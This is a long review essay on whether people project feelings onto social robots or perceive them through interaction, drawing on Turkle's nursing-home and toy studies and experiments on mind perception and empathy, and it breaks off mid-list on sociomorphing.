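# Projection or engagement: why people attribute feelings to robots, and what that means for moral status

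## What is the difference between projecting feelings onto a robot and engaging with it?

Social robots interact with people through social signals such as gaze, speech, touch and expressed emotion. They include toys, research machines, and companions for old people in nursing homes, such as the furry robot seal Paro. People who spend time with these robots often say that the robot is sad, hurt, or fond of them. There are two well-known explanations for this. One is that people project feelings onto the robot from their own needs, wishes, expectations and stories, regardless of what it does. The other is that people come to see feelings in the robot while engaging with it, because it responds to what they do.

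Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew the contrast in these words, and one of her cases shows why it is hard to apply. Turkle (2006), in *Diary*, an essay for the *London Review of Books*, describes a woman in a nursing home outside Boston whose son had broken off his relationship with her. Turkle was recording the woman's reactions as she sat with Paro. The robot turns towards a voice, so that it seems to make eye contact, and its sensors distinguish gentle stroking from rough. The woman was depressed, and she came to believe that Paro was depressed as well. She stroked it and told it: "Yes, you're sad, aren't you. It's tough out there. Yes, it's hard." Then she petted it again to comfort it and, as Turkle reads the scene, to comfort herself. (The woman is Ruth, aged 72, in Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age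 of digital companions*, and Miriam in Turkle's book *Alone Together* of 2011.)

Turkle tells this story to illustrate something she thinks teddy bears never did to people, even though a sad woman finding her own sadness in a toy seal looks like projection. Her reason comes from how her view of computers changed over twenty years.

### From the inkblot to the crying doll

In the 1980s Turkle compared the computer to a Rorschach test, in which a psychologist learns about people from what they see in inkblots. She called the computer a "second self". She told Henry Jenkins in *Does This Technology Serve Human Purposes?* that the phrase came from a thirteen-year-old who spoke of putting a little piece of her mind into the computer's mind.

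ELIZA fitted this picture well. Joseph Weizenbaum, Turkle's colleague at MIT, wrote the program in the 1960s. It picked out strings of words from what a user typed and turned them into questions, like a psychotherapist who mirrors a client's thoughts. If someone typed that their mother was making them angry, ELIZA might respond with a prompt to say more about her. Weizenbaum's students knew they were typing to a program, but they still wanted to chat with it, and some wanted to be alone with it. This disturbed Weizenbaum, and Turkle tried to reassure him. She thought the students were talking to ELIZA in a spirit of "as if", and that the gap between program and person was so wide that ELIZA was no more threatening than an interactive diary.

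Later toys made demands, and Turkle (2000), in *A new kind of object*, called them relational artefacts, meaning computational objects that recognise and respond to people's emotional states and present themselves as having such states of their own. She wrote that they "do not so much invite projection as they demand engagement". Turkle (2004), in *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?*, wrote that the Rorschach model "breaks down". Her 2006 essay contains the most quoted version of the argument. A doll or a teddy bear did nothing, so if a child thought that it wanted a hug, the child had supplied the wish. A digital doll cries inconsolably, or its speaker plays "Hug me!". Turkle concludes that with such toys "projection gives way to engagement".

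Turkle makes a stronger claim in her 2007 article than in the versions of 2004 and 2006. In the earlier versions, the child's idea that the doll wants something does not come *only* from projection, so the machine's behaviour adds a cause to the ones already at work. In the 2007 article, the idea comes from the doll's crying and *not* from projection, so the new cause replaces the old. But the same article also describes people acting out "both halves" of the relationship and "projecting the robot's side as well as their own", which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. Turkle's joint work also kept the comparison to an inkblot test. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, her study with Breazeal and colleagues of children meeting two humanoid robots, puts one of its themes under the heading "Robot as Rorschach".

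Andy, 76, her best-described nursing-home resident, also fits the weaker claim. He had a My Real Baby, a robotic infant doll whose sounds and facial expressions change with how people handle it. When he pulled a funny face at the doll, it laughed with perfect timing, which delighted him. He fed it, rubbed its back and asked whether it loved him, while assuring the researchers that it was a "toy" and not "really" alive. After three months he renamed it after his ex-wife, whom he missed badly, and used it to hold the conversations with her that the divorce had cut short. He thought it looked just like her. He seems to have needed both the doll's own laugh and the resemblance he projected onto it.

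### What the teddy bear already did

Turkle takes her idea of the passive toy from D. W. Winnicott, a British paediatrician and psychoanalyst. *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (Winnicott, 1958) describes the blanket corner or bundle of wool that a baby adopts between four and twelve months of age and then cannot sleep without. One boy tickled his nose with a bit of wool that stuck out of the end of his blanket, and named it his "Baa". Winnicott called such a thing a transitional object because the baby uses it on the way from feeling that everything is part of itself to recognising a world of separate things. It is the baby's first "not-me" possession, though the baby does not yet treat it as fully external.

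Turkle says that these objects stayed still while the child projected meanings onto them. They are the oldest example of pure projection in this debate, but Winnicott, who described them, did not think projection fully explained them. He did insist on stillness: nobody but the infant may change the object, and a mother who washes the smelly blanket may destroy its meaning. But he also required the object to seem to give warmth, or to move, or to do something else that shows "vitality or reality of its own". He denied that the object came from within the baby, since it was not a hallucination. He also thought that adults tacitly agree never to ask the child, "Did you conceive of this or was it presented to you from without?"

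Relational artefacts change who is in control. A virtual pet that gets hungry breaks Winnicott's rule by changing without its owner's permission. Writing about mothers, Winnicott argued that one who keeps meeting every need exactly is like magic to the baby, and "the object that behaves perfectly becomes no better than an hallucination". Things become real to a child partly by failing to meet the child's needs exactly. If this also applies to machines, which Winnicott did not claim, a robot's demands and refusals would do more than its compliance to make it seem like someone separate from its user.

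Turkle worries about a machine with no such friction. She borrows the idea of a "self object" from another psychoanalyst, Heinz Kohut, who used it for a person whom someone with a fragile sense of self treats as part of themselves, perfectly in tune with their every mood. Real people disappoint anyone who uses them this way, but a robot that seemed alive might not. It would respond to everything its owner did, yet the owner would still be alone, seeing only their own feelings reflected back. This suggests that responsiveness alone does not end projection.

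### Care as the source of attachment

The toys that persuaded Turkle were very simple. The Tamagotchi, which reached American children in the late 1990s, was a creature on a tiny screen in a plastic egg. The child had to play with it to fill four hearts on a "Happy" screen and feed it to fill four on a "Hunger" screen. In Japan a neglected Tamagotchi died, and some versions had a virtual graveyard. The American one became an "angel" and returned to its home planet, and the child could press a reset button to get another. Children took the job so seriously that they gave the eggs to their parents during school hours, and Tamagotchis beeped during business meetings. Turkle concludes that nurturing is the "killer app" of such machines, because people become attached to things they are asked to look after.

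Furbies followed in 1998. These furry, owl-like robots with large eyes spoke "Furbish" out of the box, and the child's task was to teach them English. Turkle gave Furbies to thirty elementary-school children to take home, and most bonded with them. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement because they wanted their own Furby "cured".

Children also talked differently about whether toys were alive. Earlier children had judged a wind-up toy by whether it moved by itself, and an electronic game of the late 1970s by whether it could think on its own. When asked whether a Furby was alive, children now talked to Turkle about affection. Katherine, five, said that hers was more alive than a Tamagotchi because "it likes to sleep with me". Jen, nine, guessed that it was alive because she liked taking care of it, then noticed that it needed batteries and withdrew part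 of the claim. In the 2006 essay, a nine-year-old decides that a Furby is "a Furby kind of alive, not an animal kind of alive". Turkle calls the new test "an object's seeming potential for mutual care", as quoted in an American Scientist review of *Alone Together*.

As Turkle and colleagues explain, the Furby only seemed to learn from its owner. A fixed program replaced Furbish with simple English phrases over time, whatever language the child spoke. Most children between five and nine nevertheless believed that they had taught it. This complicates the idea of engagement. Children's attachment grew out of their interactions with the toy, but its changing language was not a response to them. It was enough that they believed it was, and the packaging encouraged this belief with a story about a visitor from another planet who has yet to learn English.

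All of this evidence comes from fieldwork without comparison groups. Nobody gave the woman in the nursing home an inert toy seal on another afternoon to see whether she would think it was sad too. Turkle admits that many residents often kept coming to the robot sessions for the company of her research assistants, and that most, given the choice, preferred talking to a researcher. Details also differ between accounts. In the book she leaves four My Real Babies in a nursing home over a summer and finds seven in the autumn, whereas MIT News, in *Robotic pets may be bad medicine for melancholy*, reported from a lecture in 2006 that the staff had bought 25. Her cases show that people treat responsive machines with great tenderness, but they can't show how much of that tenderness comes from the machines' responsiveness.

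### Cause, truth and obligation

Turkle still does not credit the robots with minds. "I do know that Paro understood nothing", she writes of the afternoon in the nursing home, and in her 2007 article she adds that it senses nothing and cares nothing for the person holding it. She argues that eye contact, the tracking of a person's movements and friendly gestures push people's "Darwinian buttons". In her view, these cues work even when they come from something without a mind, because humans evolved in surroundings where they never had to tell a real relationship from a simulated one. When a listener at the 2006 lecture brought up the comfort that old people take in pets, Turkle answered, according to MIT News, that she was not sure what a dog can sense but that Paro "knows nothing".

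Her confidence on this point cannot rest on anything that she saw the residents do. It rests on what sort of machine Paro is. The contrast between projection and engagement therefore tends to run together three questions that need different evidence:

- What causes people to attribute feelings to the robot?
- Are the attributions true?
- What, if anything, do they oblige people to do?

The words "projection" and "engagement" make it easy to confuse how a belief arose with whether it is true. "Projection" sounds like a mistake and "engagement" like a success, especially when Turkle describes the change as one "from projection onto an object to engagement with a subject", since a subject by definition has a point of view. It is safer to use both words only to describe what causes a belief. A lonely man may project his own gloom onto a dog that happens to be miserable and be right by luck, while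 the children who believed that their Furby was learning from them had played with it for weeks and were wrong. To judge whether the way a belief arose makes it likely to be true, one would have to know whether people would have judged differently if the machine itself had been different in the relevant way.

Whether an attribution is true also depends on what people attribute. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds usually measure agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). People can attribute one without the other. The children Turkle interviewed in the early 1980s thought that computers were intelligent but that only people had emotions. Calling Paro sad credits it with experience and, taken literally, with sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Turkle rejects the attribution of sentience.

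Sentience matters to the question of obligation because many philosophers tie moral status to it. A being has moral status if it can itself be wronged, so that its interests count for its own sake. Cynthia Breazeal led the design of the robot head Kismet at MIT and felt a sharp loss when she had to leave it there. She spoke of being responsible to the robots and acknowledging their moral status. Turkle contrasts her own position with this: "My concern is centered on the humans in the equation." In *Alone Together*, two brothers disagree about buying a Paro for their mother, who is 94 and has lost her husband of seventy years. The elder wants to relieve her depression. The younger says that she has a right to be sad and needs people who have also lost husbands. They disagree about what they owe their mother, and they would still disagree if both were certain that Paro feels nothing. Turkle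 nevertheless leaves open whether robots could ever "deserve" the feelings they now evoke, a question that she wrote in 2007 "belongs to the future".

### What would tell the two apart

The question of cause, at least, is open to experiment, provided that each explanation forbids something. The usual word for what people are doing does not help here. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, including mental states, to something that is not human. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review that found seven definitions of it across 57 studies, and most often no definition at all. The commonest explicit one, from the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, speaks of "the imagined or real behavior of nonhuman agents", which covers the silent teddy bear and the crying doll alike. (Some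 researchers doubt that "human" is the right word for what people see in robots and speak of sociomorphing, the perception of a robot's actual, non-human social capacities.)

Axelsson and Shevlin propose using "anthropomorphism" only for what the user perceives and "anthropomimesis" for what the designer builds in. This distinction is useful for a test because a Furby's big eyes are the designer's work but respond to nothing. A robot with a face may draw more attributions than one without, but that would not be evidence for either projection or engagement as Turkle describes them. A fair comparison has to keep the robot's looks constant and vary something else.

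| What the researcher varies | If projection does the work | If engagement does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The person's needs, such as loneliness or low mood | Needier people see more feeling, even in a robot that does nothing | Needs matter little among people who get the same responses |
| The description of the robot, such as a name or a life story | A good story raises attributions before the robot has moved | The story fades once people have dealt with the robot |
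| Contingent behaviour, meaning behaviour that depends on what the person has just done | The same movements at unrelated moments work as well | Attributions drop when the timing no longer depends on the person |
| Shared history with the robot | Time alone adds little, or adds only what the person brings | Attributions change with what has passed between the two |

The row on contingent behaviour offers the cleanest test. A researcher can record everything a robot does with one person and play it back to another. The second person then sees the same cries and laughs, but none of them is a response to what that person does. If Andy would have kept talking to his doll even if it had laughed as often but never at his funny faces, that would point more towards projection.

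A shared history with a robot is weaker evidence of engagement than it seems. Andy named the doll after his ex-wife only after three months, by which time he had seen more of its responses but had also had more time to miss her. Descriptions can also make people believe in responses that never occur, as with the Furby. An experimenter who tells people that a robot learns from them therefore changes both the robot's description and how much its behaviour seems to depend on theirs. Ideally, a study would vary the description and the behaviour separately, and ask people afterwards whether they thought the robot had been responding to them.

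Both explanations can also be true, as Turkle's weaker claim allows. A well-timed response may have the most effect on lonely people. If so, an experiment that varied only loneliness or only timing would miss what happened between the woman and the seal.

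## How far can projection explain the feelings people see in robots?

An account of projection should predict who will see feelings in a thing, and in which things. The best-known attempt is *On seeing human*, by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007). They proposed that three factors decide how readily people treat something nonhuman as if it had a human mind: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much people want to predict and control the thing, and how much they want company. The theory is meant to be general, and a later summary, *Social Cognition Unbound*, applies it to "wrathful gods, fickle computers, and selfish genes".

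### Why people see a person in a thing

People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they know it first-hand. When they have to guess what an unfamiliar thing is doing, this knowledge comes to mind first. They correct the guess only if they know something about the thing and make the effort to use that knowledge. Anything that looks or sounds human should therefore lead people to attribute more human traits to it, because it brings their knowledge of being human to mind faster. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, a magazine article on Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples.

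Psychologists call the wish to predict and control one's surroundings effectance motivation. A machine that starts and stops for no visible reason is easier to deal with if one supposes that it wants something. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this idea in five studies. People anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable or gave people a stronger incentive to master it.

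The wish for company is the factor most relevant to nursing homes. People who lack human company can get a sense of it by treating a thing as a companion, so lonely people should see more mind in things. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 paper on human–robot interaction, cites some evidence for this. People who felt cut off from others described their pets as more thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic. Making people feel lonely strengthened their belief in God and angels, and reminding people of their social ties weakened their tendency to anthropomorphise. These examples are very different from people's responses to a robot seal, though.

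*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, a questionnaire study of 217 adults, reports mixed evidence for the theory. Lonelier people had a stronger present tendency to anthropomorphise, as the theory predicts (the standardised coefficient was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship). But people with more social ties also had a stronger tendency overall (0.29), contrary to the theory. This second result was strongest for what people recalled of their childhood, and someone with many contacts can still feel lonely. Even so, it is not safe to assume that people with few friends anthropomorphise robots more.

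The two motives may also lead people to attribute different mental states. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) points out that people seek out their friends, but watch their enemies to predict what they will do next. If so, loneliness should matter most when people attribute feelings, and unpredictability when they attribute plans.

The woman who thought Paro was depressed fits the theory well. The seal has eyes, she could not know what it would do next, and she had lost her son's company. The theory may also explain why she saw sadness in particular, since she was sad and the mind she knew best was her own.

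Projection is only part of this theory, because two of the three factors depend partly on the robot. Eyes and a voice are features of the robot, whoever looks at it. So is erratic behaviour, although an experimenter can also create the impression of it with a description. The third factor, the wish for company, depends only on the perceiver.

Epley and colleagues' theory differs from a theory of engagement. A robot that moves at random is harder to predict than one that answers, so Epley and colleagues could expect people to see more mind in the random one, whereas an engagement account predicts that people will see less.

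### What strangers see in a robot

If people attribute feelings to a robot they have never met, a relationship with it can't explain why. Projection is the obvious candidate.

People credited a robot with very little capacity for experience in the survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) that popularized the distinction between agency and experience. As Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and answered questions about their mental capacities, such as whether each could feel afraid. They rated the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about level with a dead person on experience.

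Ladak and colleagues ran a similar study of 14 current AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Their 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and each rated about half of the 26 from a picture and two sentences. The researchers measured experience with two questions, about how far each thing could feel pain and how far it could feel pleasure, whether physical or emotional. On a scale from 0 to 100, the plate scored 3.64, a Roomba vacuum cleaner 4.86 and an adult human 96.93. ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's. The highest-scoring AI system, a robotic puppy called Jennie designed for companionship, scored 16.87, far below an ant.

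Jennie ranked first for feeling but had the lowest agency score of the 14 systems (21.85), so seeming clever does not explain its rank. Jennie looks like a puppy. Participants were strangers to it, but they had just read that it gives emotional support and responds to touch and sound with realistic movements, facial expressions and vocalisations.

These low averages show that a picture and two sentences do not make most people see feelings in a robot, which limits how much projection can explain by itself. But few people filling in an online survey want anything from a robotic puppy, so we can infer little from the result about someone who badly wants a companion. A minority may also have seen much more feeling in the robot than the average suggests. And even brief exposure can raise ratings. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher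 on both agency and experience after seeing three brief prompts and its responses.

### A job, a name and a backstory

Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, tested whether a robot's purpose alone would change the feelings people see in it. In their first study, 151 people in London libraries and cafés read the same basic facts about four robots, for instance that a robot could learn movements from demonstrators. One group also read that the robots could do commercial jobs, such as guiding customers around a shop. Another group also read that they could do social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company. A third group read only the basic facts.

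In a second study, 50 people rated all three kinds of robot, this time with descriptions that said the robots were likely to bring either companionship or profits. In a third, 172 people saw photographs of robots' heads and shoulders. Wang and Krumhuber rotated the descriptions among the photographs so that the robots' looks could not explain the result. The table gives the average ratings of the robots' capacity for emotion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

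| Participants | Social purpose | Economic purpose | No purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151, text only | 25.9 | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| 50, text only | 27.3 | 17.1 | 18.8 |
| 172, photographs and text | 36.9 | 24.1 | 24.7 (social group), 21.9 (economic group) |

The gap between social and commercial robots in the first study is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a one-sentence description. The description raised perceived emotion but barely changed ratings of the robots' capacity to think and control themselves, which were 68.3 for social robots and 68.5 for commercial ones. But people still thought the social robots much better at thinking than at feeling, and Wang and Krumhuber acknowledge that a social purpose raised perceived emotion only to a limited extent.

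These robots did nothing, so the participants' expectations must have produced the difference, as a projection account predicts. But the participants may also have been making a sensible guess about the machine. A company has more reason to give emotions, or something that looks like them, to a robot built to comfort lonely people than to one built to sell groceries. Someone who reasons like this is using information about the robot, even if the conclusion is wrong. The experiments can't separate this inference from wishful thinking.

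In a fourth study, 110 people imagined that an electromagnetic shock was about to hit a laboratory and that they could shelter three of four robots. The robots had high or low social value, or high or low economic value. People expected the robot with high social value to feel the most pain and sadness, rating it 3.62 on a scale up to 7, against 2.29 to 2.43 for the others. Wang and Krumhuber report effects of at least d = 1.34, where d is the gap in standard deviations. However, the gaps were 1.2 to 1.3 points and the standard deviations were 1.7 to 2.3, so the conventional calculation gives a d of between 0.6 and 0.7.

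Participants were least willing to sacrifice this robot (2.95), but they were also reluctant to sacrifice the one with high economic value (3.60). They were much more willing to sacrifice the two with low value (5.56 and 5.45). Most of the difference came from how valuable a robot was, whatever the kind of value. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the otherwise unexplained variation a factor accounts for, was 0.60 for the level of value and 0.06 for its interaction with the kind of value. So participants may have been more concerned with protecting useful property than with sparing a robot pain.

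In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a simple robotic object and measured how much they hesitated. They varied whether the robot moved in a lifelike way and whether it came with a story, and assessed each person's general tendency to empathise. They found that empathic concern and hesitation were more strongly related when the robot had a story.

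In an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Kate Darling said that people with high empathy "didn't much care about the object when it was just an object", but responded very differently once the robot bug was called Frank and had a backstory. People with low empathy, she said, did not care either way.

If Darling's description is right, a story needs a receptive listener to have an effect. This is good evidence for projection, because the story changed nothing about the robot. But hesitation is an ambiguous measure, since people can hesitate to smash Frank without thinking that it feels pain. A name might suggest that somebody values the object, and an empathic person might be reluctant to smash it for that reason. People can also hesitate because they don't want to look cruel in front of a researcher.

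### Watching robots get hurt

People sometimes react strongly when a robot they have never met is harmed. The robot hitchBOT hitchhiked across several countries for over a year before unknown attackers destroyed it. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* (Chin, Haring and Kim, 2023) cites an analysis of the public response, including Twitter posts, that found a significant negative emotional reaction. Few of those people can have met hitchBOT, although many would have known about its travels.

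The same review covers a brain-imaging experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2014), who showed people videos of a human or Pleo, a toy robot that looks like a baby dinosaur, being treated in a friendly or violent way. The review reports that people expressed concern and pity for the tortured robot, and that humans and robots produced similar patterns of activity in viewers' amygdala, insula and inferior frontal gyrus, regions that researchers link to emotion and empathy. But Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, note that violence against a human produced more activity in the right limbic system than violence against the robot did.

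Suzuki and colleagues showed fifteen students photographs of human and robot hands in seven everyday situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. Each picture also had a harmless version, in which the knife or similar object was a small distance from the hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical response, and the main measure was a late wave called the P3.

Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the wave was larger for painful pictures than for harmless ones (partial eta squared 0.68), and this effect did not differ significantly between human and robot hands. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the effect was significant only for the human hand. But the difference between the two hands was not significant (p = 0.079), so this result does not establish that the effect differed between them.

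Failing to find a difference among 15 people is weak evidence that the brain treats the two hands alike. The robot hand also had the same basic shape as the human one, and the photographs showed both from the owner's point of view. On some trials the students had to say whether a picture was painful, which gave them a reason to look for pain. In earlier research that Suzuki and colleagues cite, the late response shrank when people did not attend to pain. The late response may therefore partly reflect attention to a knife touching a finger. When the students later rated how much pain the owner of each hand felt, their ratings of painful and harmless pictures differed more for human hands than for robot hands.

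In a newer study, *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 students ten human and ten robot faces, either untouched or pierced by a needle. They measured activity in the students' prefrontal cortex with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain.

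In one study, scans showed no significant difference between people's responses to humans and robots. But they also showed no difference between responses to faces with a needle and faces without one. If the scans did not detect a response to pain in a human face, they can't show that people respond to a robot's pain in the same way.

The students' own ratings were more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated pain higher in faces with a needle (partial eta squared works out at about 0.56) and higher in humans than in robots (about 0.23). The needle raised the ratings as much for robots as for humans.

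Researchers can also use videos to test whether how a robot is treated changes the feelings people attribute to it. *Differential Facial Articulacy in Robots and Humans Elicit Different Levels of Responsiveness* (Konijn and Hoorn, 2020) compared friendly and harmful treatment of a human, of Alice (a robot with a movable, humanlike face) and of Nao (a small robot with a fixed face). About 90 people rated each one. Harmful treatment raised the average score for negative feelings from 14.0 to 21.5 for the human, from 15.5 to 19.4 for Alice and from 16.1 to 18.9 for Nao. The treatment accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in the human's scores, 6 per cent in Alice's and 4 per cent in Nao's, though the result for Nao was not quite statistically significant.

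So people do not need a relationship with a robot to see distress in it. But projection does not explain everything these viewers saw, because what they saw depended on what happened to the robot. A video may even show the robot responding to somebody else, for example by whimpering when that person squeezes it. Videos and pictures therefore keep much of the robot's part in an interaction but remove the viewer's. To find out what taking part adds, researchers would need to compare people before and after they spend time with a robot, as an experiment with the toy robot Cozmo did.

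### Feeling for a robot and believing that it feels

Empathy is also a poor guide to belief. People flinch when a character in a film gets hurt, even though they know the actor is fine. They may be doing something similar with robots, knowingly playing along. Chicago Booth reports that when people considered objects, the brain regions they use to infer other people's mental states became active. Epley, however, says this suggests that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". But people can use the same mental processes to follow a story and to understand a neighbour, so the activity can show that they are thinking about a mind, but not that they believe the mind exists.

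The wording of a question also matters. Before the brain study, Chin and colleagues asked 63 people online for words describing what the human or robot in each picture was feeling. For robots with a needle in the face, the most common word was "pain", which people gave 179 times, compared with 167 times for humans. They also gave "broken" 35 times for these robots. Even for untouched robots, where "neutral" was the most common word with 87 mentions, people gave "sad" 63 times, "happy" 53 times and "fear" 52 times.

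These answers look very different from those in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, where a robotic puppy scored under 17 out of 100 for its capacity to feel pain and pleasure. This is probably because Chin and colleagues invited people to name a feeling by asking which one a robot had, whereas Ladak and colleagues asked how much a machine could feel, and most people answered that it could feel very little. The same person could give both answers without changing their mind about robots.

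Responses to the untouched faces come closest to isolating the perceiver's contribution, because nothing is happening to the robots. In the study of 39 students, Chin and colleagues also measured personal distress, a person's tendency to become anxious in tense situations. Students who scored higher on it saw more pain in the untouched robots (r = 0.38). This fits the inkblot comparison, since anxious people would be expected to find pain in a face that shows none. However, the relationship disappeared when the robots had needles in their faces (r = −0.11), and the first correlation could easily be due to chance because it is one of 45 reported for a small sample.

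## Why do some researchers say that interaction does the work?

Most participants in the studies of projection were spectators. Some researchers think that such studies leave out the main reason people see feelings in robots, which is that people interact with them. These researchers disagree about what that interaction involves. Gabriella Airenti, a developmental psychologist at the University of Turin, thinks that people treat the robot as a conversation partner, and that doing so involves attributing mental states to it. The philosopher Johanna Seibt and her colleagues think that people perceive social abilities that the robot really has. The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel think that emotion arises between partners as they adjust to each other.

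Airenti's account requires almost nothing of the robot, Seibt's requires it to have a real ability, and Damiano and Dumouchel's requires it to be a partner that responds from moment to moment.

### A place in the conversation

People sometimes plead with a car that won't start, then drive to work without a thought for its feelings once it does. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, argues that the difference lies in whether the driver is addressing the car, since the car and the driver's beliefs about cars stay the same. People get others to cooperate by talking to them, and anyone who talks to a thing treats it as having intentions and as directing its actions at the speaker. The driver comes to see the car as stubborn in the act of scolding it, not beforehand.

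Airenti counts it as anthropomorphism when the moon seems to look back at a viewer or share their sadness, but not when the viewer merely sees a face in it. People are most likely to anthropomorphize things that help them or get in their way, such as a coffee maker or a door that sticks. They are even more likely to anthropomorphize robots, because makers build robots to interact with people.

Her main evidence comes from infancy. Almost from birth, babies take turns with adults in exchanges that resemble dialogue, and adults treat a baby's sounds and smirks as replies. Babies also see goals in the movements of very simple things. In one experiment, twelve-month-olds watched a dot go round an obstacle to reach another dot. They were puzzled when the dot still made the detour after the obstacle was gone. In another, three-month-olds looked longer at a wooden block that helped a second block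 up a hill than at one that pushed it down.

Airenti's *The Cognitive Bases of Anthropomorphism* describes how babies start to bring objects into their exchanges with people at about nine months, for instance in games of give and take. By eighteen months they pretend, and can give a doll or even a pebble a turn in the conversation. By three at the latest, they can tell pretence from reality. Children thus learn to treat things as partners at an age when they can hardly have a theory about which things have minds.

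The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young children believe things like the sun are alive and conscious. He asked children whether the sun moves, and a six-year-old told him that it follows people when they walk. Piaget would then ask which of two people the sun would follow if they walked in opposite directions. Airenti objects that such questions made children state a belief about something they had probably never considered. A child who calls the rain naughty may mean no more by it than an adult who says the same after rain spoils their gardening.

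If anthropomorphism depends on whom a person is addressing, it should switch on and off. Airenti compares it to a picture in which people see either the figure or the ground, and says there are no degrees in between. In their theory of projection, Epley and colleagues treat scolding a computer and praying to a god as weaker and stronger versions of the same kind of belief. Airenti denies that a driver who talks to a car has even a weak belief that it has a mind. Her clearest case comes from the psychologist Karl Bühler, who remarked that a child can treat a piece of wood as a beloved baby and throw it into the fire a moment later. Andy, the nursing-home resident who asked his doll whether it loved him while telling the researchers that it was a toy, fits the prediction just as well.

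A robot experiment by Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues, which Airenti cites, supports her more directly. It tested whether eighteen-month-olds would look where a humanoid robot was looking. The children were more likely to do so if they had first seen the robot communicate with an adult. Neither a humanlike body nor independent movement was enough. The robot had not yet responded to the children themselves, so watching a machine interact with someone else can matter too.

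### Who fills the robot's mind?

For Airenti, a conversation partner can be completely silent. When a mother tells her daughter that the teddy bear is staring at her and wants her to drink her milk, she makes the bear a partner, though it does nothing. Turkle, by contrast, thought that engagement began with toys that respond. Airenti thinks that the particular feelings people attribute to a partner come from the people themselves. In her view, ELIZA worked because it supplied only the form of a dialogue, so users could fill in the rest. She expects people to warm to robots that leave room for projection, and to find it disturbing or fake when robots display emotions.

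On this account, interaction and projection work together. Interaction leads the person to treat the robot as someone to talk to, and the person decides what that someone feels. The woman who told Paro that it was sad fits this account closely, since the sadness was hers. Andy fits less well, because he was delighted by the doll's own laugh, and Airenti thinks that kind of display gets in the way.

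She distrusts such displays because people constantly adjust their expressions to each other, and she thinks robots do not. She cites experiments by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen in which mothers and babies sat in separate rooms and saw each other on live video. After some minutes, the researchers played each baby an earlier recording of its mother. The mother looked and sounded as friendly as before, but she no longer responded to what the baby did, and the babies became distressed. When the researchers showed mothers a replay of their babies, several mothers remarked that the interaction was odd.

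This is the replay test for contingent behaviour, described earlier for robots, applied to human partners. It shows that timing matters to people from the first months of life. This suggests that a robot's display of emotion might fail if it is badly timed, but not that all such displays must fail. Whether robots can keep up with a person's expressions is an engineering question, and the answer can change.

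Airenti's claim that no belief is involved also relies heavily on cases like cars, which nobody thinks have feelings. People are less sure about robots. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, cite studies in which children and adults, including elderly people, classed social robots as neither alive nor not alive, and neither sentient nor not sentient. Someone who is unsure may talk to a robot as a partner and come away a little more convinced that it has feelings.

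Airenti concludes from her own evidence about pets that owners' relationships with their animals shape what they believe about them, and that owners then struggle to make these beliefs consistent. Owners credit their own animals with emotions that they do not credit to other people's. Similarly, three-year-olds in one study attributed more mental states to the toy they were attached to than to their favourite other toy. If relationships shape beliefs about pets, they may also shape beliefs about robots. The feelings that someone attributes to a robot after living with it for months may then partly reflect what they believe about it.

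Airenti's account is also difficult to test. In experiments by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, people found a robot unnerving when they merely read that it had emotions. Airenti explains this by separating description from interaction. People scold their cars, but no one would seriously describe a car as having bad intentions, and answering a questionnaire means giving a description. This could explain why strangers gave the robotic puppy Jennie such a low score for feeling. But it also means that ratings can hardly count as evidence against her account, because people filling in a questionnaire are no longer interacting with the robot. To test her claim that there are no degrees, researchers would have to record how people behave while they interact with the robot, such as when they start and stop talking to it.

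### Seeing what the robot can really do

Seibt argues that when people treat a robot "as if" it were a partner, the robot is simulating part of a social interaction, and the person need not be playing make-believe. On the traditional view, a social interaction needs two partners who both have consciousness, intentions and an understanding of each other. If robots lack these, a person who greets one is either mistaken or pretending. In *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, Hakli and Seibt call for a way of describing what people do with robots without assuming from the outset that the robots have beliefs and intentions.

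In 2020 Seibt, Christina Vestergaard and Malene Damholdt gave a name to what the person is doing. Social interaction with robots, they argued, need not be "the projection of imaginary or fictional human social capacities". People can instead perceive capacities that are social but not human, and the three researchers call this sociomorphing. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, quote the five marks by which they define it:

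- It is direct perception.
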